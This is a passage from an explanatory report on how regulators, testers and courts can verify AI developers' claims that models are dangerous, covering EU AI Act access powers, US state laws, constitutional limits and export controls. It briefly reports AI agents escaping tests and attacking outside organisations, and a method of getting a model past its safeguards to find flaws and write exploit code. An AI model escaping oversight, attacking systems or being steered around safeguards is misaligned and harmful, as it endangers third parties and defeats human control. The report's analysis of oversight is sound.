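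Tests of Mythos Preview on code that Anthropic hadn't showcased gave mixed results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the model found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, along with several false alarms. The article also credits the model with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox fixed in April. The two results are compatible because other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and curl does far less than a browser.

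Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* later ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one class of flaw, which lets an application's users open other people's records. An open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. The comparison is rough because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method, and Mythos was searching for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

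All the direct reproductions cover only the flaws Anthropic chose to describe, so a verifier can learn little from them about the thousands of findings that remain sealed in its ledger. The results also go out of date quickly. Willison noted the release of Mythos 5.2 on 10 November, so the April comparisons concern a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Repeating them with newer models is difficult because those models' training data may include descriptions of the flaws.

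Reproduction can also spread the danger. Gokaslan and Cohen publicly released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding, and Aisle's scanner is free for attackers as well as maintainers. The testers did withhold details of the unfixed flaws they found. Provos did not name the affected software, and Fort published a hash of his write-up, as Anthropic had done, so some of the evidence against Anthropic's claim is also secret for now.

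### Proteins that only approved researchers can see

A dispute over the software that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous genes shows another way to permit a retest. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in a Microsoft-led study in *Science* that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often missed them. They had generated tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins on a computer and run them through four screening tools. Before publishing, they worked with the tools' makers on a fix, after which the tools caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

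The team withheld the sequences and some of the code from the public but let other researchers apply for them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the material in tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A panel of experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign terms of use. IBBIS can relax the restrictions later, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

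The claim about screening has held up well. The toolmakers had the data and a commercial reason to dispute the result, but they changed their software instead. The study is much weaker evidence that someone could make a working toxin this way, because the team made none of the dangerous proteins and relied on software to predict which variants would still function.

This arrangement lets a sceptic repeat the test without anyone having to publish or rediscover the data. However, the sceptic has to satisfy the panel, and everyone else has to trust the people the panel approves. The arrangement also suits some hazard claims better than others. An approved researcher can run the stored sequences through a screening tool and count how many it misses. With a similar archive of Mythos Preview's exploits, a researcher could confirm that the exploits work but could not measure how often the model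 produces one.

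## What regulators can demand

Most of the tests described so far took place because the developer agreed to them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to order the maker of an advanced model to answer questions and open the model for testing. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. California and New York mainly ask for documents, while the British and American government testers rely on the developer's consent.

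### Powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the AI Office's powers escalate from requesting information, to testing the model, to ordering the developer to reduce a risk, if necessary by withdrawing the model from the market.

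The Commission's website gives the text of each power. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents a developer must already keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading reply. Lawyers may answer on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

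*Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself, on either of two grounds:

1. The information it already has is not enough to show whether the developer is complying.
2. It wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

The second ground suits a hazard claim because the AI Office doesn't need to suspect the developer of breaking a rule. It must still consult a board of member states' representatives first and give the developer its reasons.

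Article 78 requires everyone who handles this information to keep it confidential. It also limits authorities to the data they strictly need and makes them delete it afterwards.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing access, ignoring an order, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". In each case the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake made with reasonable care should not lead to a fine.

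A regulator that wanted to check a claim like Anthropic's about Mythos Preview could use Article 91 to ask for the exploits, but it would then have working attacks that showed little about reliability. Under Article 92, it could instead run the model on flaws that maintainers have already fixed, so nobody would have to hand over an unfixed one. Article 78 also supports testing, since an authority that can settle the question with a test doesn't strictly need the exploits.

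The AI Office prefers informal technical dialogue to using either power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls such dialogue its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases in which dialogue isn't enough.

### As much access as an employee

Article 92 mentions access through the developer's programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", which could mean almost anything. The Commission filled in the details on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Depending on the purpose of the test, it can demand:

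- use of the model through the interface that customers use, or through the developer's internal systems
- the source code and the weights
- the computers on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is working

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the list of what it can request is not exhaustive. In principle, this goes beyond the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues set out.

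If employees use a safeguards-off version, the Commission can ask for it too, although the regulation doesn't mention such versions explicitly. Developers must not impose technical limits that "materially impede" the test, and a filter that sends every dangerous question to a weaker model would surely do that. The Commission's order must also specify the means and conditions of access, and it can set a minimum speed. This should prevent a developer from technically complying with a connection too slow to finish a long cyber test.

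A further clause lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise the developer could read the regulator's questions. The double-blind pilots tried to solve this problem with protected hardware. A legal order costs less than such hardware, but it doesn't prove that the logging has stopped. The Commission could check by asking for an attestation of the software on the developer's servers.

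Switching off the logs may also leave the developer with no record of what happened if a tester misuses the model or an agent gets out of the test, as one did at AISI. The Commission would therefore need to keep its own full log.

The European Commission will also need a secure place to work. When reporters asked in the spring how it would protect a powerful model, its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

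### The outside experts

The AI Office is small for this job. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Much of the testing may therefore fall to outside experts, whom the Commission can pick from its scientific panel, a standing list or an open call.

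The July regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and to review the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably wise, because the people with the most experience of testing leading models usually got it by working with their developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the AI Office's own team.

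Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. It can dismiss an expert whose security lapses or whose independence is in serious doubt. A developer may object to an expert with reasons but cannot veto the appointment. This gives the expert a stronger position than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, since Anthropic could have blocked publication.

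### The confidentiality ring

If the Commission decides to pursue a fine, it first sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from others, such as a rival company, a testing firm or the victim of an attack. The July regulation handles this in two stages.

The developer gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. A confidentiality ring of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts gets every document on the Commission's file without redactions. Members of the ring can't work for the developer or tell it what they have read. The Commission can make them read some or all of the documents on its own premises. If a member takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, they have to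 tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact documents that may be too harmful to show even to the ring. It must first weigh the harm that disclosure would do to "the party that submitted the documents" against the developer's need to see the full documents to defend itself. This test does not include harm to the public.

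Suppose a hospital sends the Commission a report on how a model broke into its network, including a flaw the hospital hasn't fixed. Disclosure could hurt the hospital, so the exception applies. Suppose instead that a university biologist submits a working protocol that a model wrote for a dangerous virus. The biologist would lose little if a dozen lawyers and experts read it, but a leak could kill many people. Read literally, the exception gives the Commission no reason to withhold the protocol.

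This gap probably comes from competition law, where regulators have used confidentiality rings for years. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites *RegioJet*, in which the EU's top court recognised that national courts may use these rings to protect sensitive information. The secrets in a competition case are typically prices and contracts, and disclosing them mainly hurts the company that owns them.

### Hazardous content and business secrets

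The AI Act as a whole covers more than trade secrets. Under *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the Act, authorities should also protect public and national security, whereas Margoni and King (2026) describe Article 78 as protecting trade secrets within limits set by the public interest. Given the recital, a virus protocol with no commercial owner should still count as confidential. The July regulation also refers repeatedly to "other confidential information" alongside business secrets.

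The Commission can probably use this wording to keep hazardous content from the public and from the developer's staff. It may also be able to keep some of that content from the ring, because the right to see the file doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. If the AI Office ran a test and recorded the model's answers in an internal report, it could argue that this exclusion covers the answers. The argument is weaker for material that an outsider sent in, or for answers that the Commission needs as evidence.

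The Commission can ask a document's supplier to mark the confidential parts, justify each one and provide a redacted version. If the supplier doesn't, the Commission may treat the whole document as not confidential. This is a sensible penalty for a company that won't explain its business secrets, but it suits a virus protocol badly, because the protocol is dangerous whether or not the supplier complies. The Commission doesn't have to apply the rule in such a case, but it could remove the risk by deciding for itself what is hazardous and adding harm to the public to the test for withholding documents.

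### Five months to reach Mythos

The Commission had none of these powers when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. It held four or five meetings with Anthropic over the following weeks, according to The Decoder. Regnier avoided the question when asked whether the Commission had formally requested Mythos.

The pressure grew in May. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* recounts that 30 members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to seek access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco to ask for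 access to the model.

In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to grant access. Virkkunen pointed out that developers would have to give access where necessary once the AI Office had its full powers in August, Agence Europe reported. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

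ENISA got access to Astra within about a week of its release, but didn't get access to Mythos until five months after the first Mythos announcement. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which suggests a negotiated arrangement rather than an order under Article 92. The prospect of an order may have helped, but the Commission hasn't said so.

By the time ENISA got access, Anthropic had moved on from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. A European test could show what the newer model can do, but not whether Anthropic's April claims were right. The Next Web points out that neither side has said which configuration ENISA received. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is testing the model with or without safeguards. An order under Article 92 would have had to specify such conditions.

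### Questions since August

The Commission began with Article 91. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information by 26 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. The set sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of their training data. The other went to an unstated number of developers, including some of the most advanced, and concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

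The safety questions came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations over the summer. Officials said that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But in November Virkkunen said, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

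Questions like these are useful because a developer can answer them without describing any attack methods. But the answers are limited by what the developer knows, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

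### Models that nobody can buy

It isn't clear that the AI Act covers the models that matter most here. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

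That reading would cover a model that escapes, but not obviously one that stays in the laboratory because its developer says it is too dangerous to release. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might be unable to test a developer's alarming claim about an internal model. Mythos Preview is a less clear case because Anthropic supplied it to about fifty organisations, and the answer may depend on whether any of them used it in the EU.

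The Commission would at least know that such a model existed, because developers have to notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Most of the relevant companies have also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to having qualified outsiders test each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A developer that underestimates a hazard may therefore skip the test that would have exposed the mistake.

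### Documents in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly, because it applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for not following it. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

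Information like this would help a verifier address the concerns about internal models that Mills reported. But it is only a summary, and SB 53 gives California no right to check the summary by running the model. The Commission can demand deep access to models, but perhaps only once they are on the market. California learns about models that are not yet on the market only from their developers.

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. Because public safety is a separate ground, a developer can withhold a virus protocol without claiming that it is a trade secret.

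SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text but not to show it to anyone routinely, so a false reason for a redaction could easily go unnoticed. METR caught one in Anthropic's report only because it could read the redacted text. California could improve the rule with little effort by requiring developers to publish a hash of the full document alongside the redacted version, so that nobody could alter the full text undetected.

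Regulators can also get information from employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk if they tell California's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen add that any California-based employee who reports a breach of the law is also protected, and that a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk could be such a breach. The Commission has also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

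New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor negotiated amendments, it now closely resembles California's SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and generally 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

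The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in injury lawsuits. This protection would encourage developers to submit to an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, addressed part of that problem by proposing a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

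### Testing by consent

The federal government's testers at CAISI work under voluntary agreements with developers, and no statute entitles Britain's AISI to demand a model. Yet AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, when the Commission was still asking for meetings. A tester with expertise and a good relationship with the developer can evidently get access faster than a regulator whose law hasn't taken effect. But the developer can end the arrangement, as it can with any closed test.

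| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | CAISI and AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can they demand? | Information, and access to the model and its weights | Published frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | Much the same as California, with more detail and faster incident reports | Nothing; developers volunteer access |
| Who sees it? | The Commission and its experts; a confidentiality ring if there is a case | The public sees redacted documents; the state gets the summaries and incident reports | The public and the state | The testers, who publish some findings |
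| What may the developer withhold? | Little from the Commission | Trade secrets, and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as California | Whatever it likes |
| What is the maximum fine for a false claim? | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None specific to AI testing |

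Lying to CAISI would still be risky, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime in the US, even if the agency had no power to ask the question.

The EU's fines are far larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so California's fine matters mainly for the publicity and the accompanying finding of dishonesty. The EU's fines could hurt such a company financially. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a misleading reply, and each new step in its investigation restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten. If a developer opens a sealed document two years after replying to the Commission, and the document doesn't match the reply, the Commission can still fine the developer.

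### Penalties for exaggeration

None of these laws sets a separate penalty for overstating a danger, but two of them are broad enough to cover it. Article 101 punishes misleading information without specifying whether it must overstate or understate the danger. A developer that told the Commission its model had produced 181 working exploits, when the model had produced 18, would be as exposed to a penalty as one that reported 18 instead of 181.

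Article 101's penalty for misleading information covers replies to the Commission, not public announcements. If a company exaggerated its model's hazards in a blog post, the Commission couldn't fine it for that unless the post broke another rule in the Act. By contrast, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, wherever the developer makes them. Its wording doesn't limit the prohibition to reassuring statements, but it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

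SB 53's weakness is its narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out autonomously and the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a model makes human hackers ten times as productive might fall outside that definition. The claim would also be hard to disprove if California couldn't test the model.

Regulators have shown more interest in developers overstating hazards than in developers understating them. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that warnings about AI wiping out humanity might be part of the marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Taking developers at their word discourages some exaggeration, since the July regulation lets the Commission provisionally keep a model off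 the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. But it doesn't deter a company that already planned to withhold its model, and it gives a company that wants to sell its model a reason to keep quiet about real dangers.

Fining developers for every false alarm would make this worse. The Californian scientists who thought their botulinum toxin had no antidote were mistaken, but they were right to warn people. Regulators could reasonably punish false statements of fact, such as an invented success rate or test, and leave honest predictions alone. The Commission can already do this for models the Act covers. When a developer announces that a model is too dangerous to release, the AI Office can use Article 91 to request the number of attempts, the number of successes and the test conditions. The answers needn't contain any hazardous content,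 and the developer would be liable for false answers, whether they overstated or understated the hazard.

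## Legal and practical limits on compelled disclosure

A regulator with a legal power to demand evidence may still not get it. The developer can challenge the demand in court, or another law may forbid the handover. A regulator that does get the material then has to keep it safe. Much depends on whether the regulator tells the developer to publish information, to hand it over in confidence, or to let the regulator test the model. In the United States, the main objections to such demands come from the Constitution, and they probably have about this much force:

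| Objection | Publish it | Hand it over in confidence | Allow a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable search | Little | Enough to get a hearing first | Enough to require a warrant or hearing first |
| Self-incrimination | None for companies | None for companies | None for companies |
| Taking of trade secrets | Strong, if the secret is real | Weak | Weak, if the weights stay on the developer's servers |
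| Compelled speech | Strong for opinions and forecasts, weaker for facts | Usually weak | Very weak |

Courts are most likely to block a disclosure order when it requires publication. This is less of a problem for hazard claims, because a sensible regulator wouldn't want to publish a working exploit or a virus protocol.

### Searches

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that made them show their guest records to any police officer who asked or risk up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The city could still make hotels keep the records, and the police could still get them with a subpoena that the owner could contest.

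A developer could therefore use *Patel* to insist on a hearing, but probably not to keep its records from the regulator, because agencies usually win such hearings. Under *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a subpoena for business records has to be relevant, limited in scope and specific enough that complying isn't an unreasonable burden. A request for the transcripts of forty named test runs should meet that standard, but a request for everything a company knows about dangerous capabilities might not.

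A test on the developer's own servers is closer to an inspection. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) generally requires workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner turns them away, but they don't need to suspect a violation. They only need to show that they chose the business under a reasonable, neutral plan. The Supreme Court lets inspectors skip the warrant in a few closely regulated industries, and in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Courts seem unlikely to add AI, which is far less regulated. The main effect of the Fourth Amendment would therefore be to delay a regulator, though a delay of a few weeks matters if the developer is about to release the model.

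### Self-incrimination

Test records can incriminate a company, for example by showing that it lied in an earlier report. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to hand over some kinds of incriminating evidence, but the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a company can't refuse on that ground. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a man who ran two small companies argued that he would incriminate himself by producing their records. The Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf, but that prosecutors could not use the fact that he had personally produced them as evidence against him.

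Employees can still refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them personally. This could be an obstacle, because the engineer who knows why a test was set up strangely may also have the most to lose by explaining it. Prosecutors can overcome such a refusal by granting immunity, but they may be reluctant to do so before they know what the engineer did.

Companies have slightly more protection in the EU. While investigating a suspected plastics cartel in the 1980s, the European Commission ordered Orkem, a French chemicals company, to answer questions. The Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989) that a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove its guilt, but that the Commission can't make it admit the offence. The court struck out questions that effectively presupposed a price-fixing agreement and asked how it worked.

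*Orkem* is a competition case, but its reasoning should carry over to the Commission's requests under the AI Act. The Commission could ask how often a model left its test environment in July and demand the logs. It probably couldn't make the developer explain why its precautions were illegally weak. This limit matters little to a verifier, since numbers and logs are better evidence than an admission drafted by lawyers. The court that decided *Orkem* held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that individuals have a broader right to silence than companies.

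### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its own pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of this data and use it when assessing rival products.

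The Supreme Court held that whether publishing Monsanto's data was a taking depended on when the company had submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such promise before 1972, and after 1978 it submitted data to sell pesticides knowing that the agency might publish it. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the publication.

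A legislature can therefore avoid much of the problem, but not all of it, by saying in advance what a regulator may publish. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish the lists if that might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would be an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* partly because the state offered the companies nothing of comparable value in return for their secrets.

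The harm in both cases came from rivals learning the secret, so requiring a confidential report is much easier to defend. Requiring a test is easier still to defend if the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The regulator would have to show that it can keep the material confidential, because a secret loses its value to its owner once it leaks.

Property law is also poorly suited to protecting hazardous content. California defines a trade secret partly as information that is valuable because others don't know it, according to PPC Land's account of a recent case. Exploits may qualify, since governments and brokers buy them. A protocol for making a virus has no lawful buyers, so a developer might struggle to claim it as a trade secret, even though leaking it would do far more damage than leaking an exploit.

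### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and businesses now use it to challenge many kinds of mandatory reports. The traditional rule favours regulators. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no legal fees if they lost, without warning that they might still owe other costs. The Supreme Court upheld the duty to warn, holding that a government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and doesn't burden the business too much.

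Developers are more likely to quote *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this was probably unconstitutional. The companies would have had to take positions on controversial subjects, which is different from telling customers the terms of a sale. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

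The Ninth Circuit drew the line more precisely on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to California's climate reporting laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the judges, by two to one, treated the following duties differently:

| What companies must report | The court's view | Nearest equivalent in a hazard claim |
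|---|---|---|
| Their own emissions, and those from the energy they buy | Probably lawful | Attempts made and exploits produced |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other independent companies | Probably unlawful | How many outside organisations run vulnerable software |
| The financial risks that climate change poses to them | Probably unlawful | A forecast of the chance of catastrophe |

The last column is an analogy that the ruling itself does not make. If the analogy holds, a state can most safely order developers to publish facts about existence and reliability, because those concern the developer's own tests. Consequence depends largely on other people's computers and on predictions. The court objected to the climate-risk reports because companies would have to make "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments", and a forecast of how much damage a model might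 do is at least predictive.

This could be a problem for the catastrophic risk frameworks that SB 53 requires. California would reply that preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than informing investors. That argument is good but may not be enough, because strict scrutiny also requires a close fit between the interest and the law. The November ruling was preliminary. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked even the basic emissions reports, reasoning that they don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

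A requirement to report confidentially is generally easier to defend than one to disclose publicly, but courts can still reject it. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors in confidence until the Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The decision rested on freedom of association, which is easier to invoke for donor lists than for test results. The case also showed that the state had failed to keep the filings confidential, as one of the charities found nearly 2,000 of them on the attorney general's public website.

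An order to allow a test barely involves the developer's speech. The regulator asks the questions and writes up the answers, so the developer doesn't have to endorse them.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most important pending case on compelled disclosure by AI developers is about training data. California's AB 2013 has since 1 January 2026 required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their public models. The law lists twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

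xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law that month. It called the summary compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets, and said the law was too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes its warning that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection.

On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it proceeds. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to prevail. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".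 The takings claim failed at this stage for a similar reason. xAI had to show that the law would make it reveal actual trade secrets, and PPC Land describes its argument as too abstract.

xAI can't identify a secret in open court without giving it away. (The next section covers how judges deal with this in private.) It argued on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that the law requires only a general description and that xAI still hasn't named a specific secret it would have to publish.

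*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the training data summary required by California's AB 2013 to an ingredient label and stresses that it doesn't reveal source code or weights. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring for California, because Massachusetts lost *Philip Morris v. Reilly* over a law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. But that law required them to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, while AB 2013 lets developers be much vaguer.

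The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their summaries. A ruling for xAI would suspend the law only for that company, and only while the main case continues.

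If xAI defeats even a requirement to publish a high-level summary, states will find it harder to require public reports on hazards. If it loses because its objections were too general, a developer who wants to withhold test results will need to specify which results and explain how a rival could use them.

### Nuclear secrets and export controls

Some laws forbid sharing information even when the developer and the regulator both want it shared. The strictest is the US Atomic Energy Act. Its Restricted Data category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

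Most secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is classified from the start, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law can restrict a private citizen's own work in this way.

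If a model wrote an accurate nuclear bomb design, the design would seem to meet the definition of Restricted Data immediately. The developer couldn't then prove its hazard claim by sending the design to California's emergency office or the European Commission. Someone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for up to ten years. The practical solution is to leave the testing to people with security clearances, as Anthropic does with the National Nuclear Security Administration. A foreign or state regulator would then have to rely on the American government's word for the result.

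Export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a "deemed export". An American developer may therefore need a licence to share some material with a foreign regulator, or with a foreign expert working for an American regulator.

The main US export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, so they rank the three demands in the opposite order from other laws. A developer could in some cases face fewer export restrictions on publishing a document than on sending it privately to a foreign government. The problem is smaller for software flaws, because the rules on hacking tools exempt much of the technical information that people share to report and fix a vulnerability. There are also exceptions for some allied governments.

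### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the American government also used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

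The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It said on 12 June that it had received "only verbal evidence" of a narrow way to get around the safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. However, it had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order.

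The usual roles were reversed in this case, with the government claiming that a model was too dangerous for foreigners to use and the developer wanting proof. The government may have had better evidence that was unsafe to share, but developers say the same about their own hazard claims, and a verifier shouldn't accept that reason more readily from a government.

Anthropic's main reply, on uplift, was that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that all eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Critics had made much the same argument in April against Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview. The argument is more persuasive here because it covers the exploit as well as the flaws, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its product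 back. An outsider with Amazon's report could have repeated the comparison cheaply.

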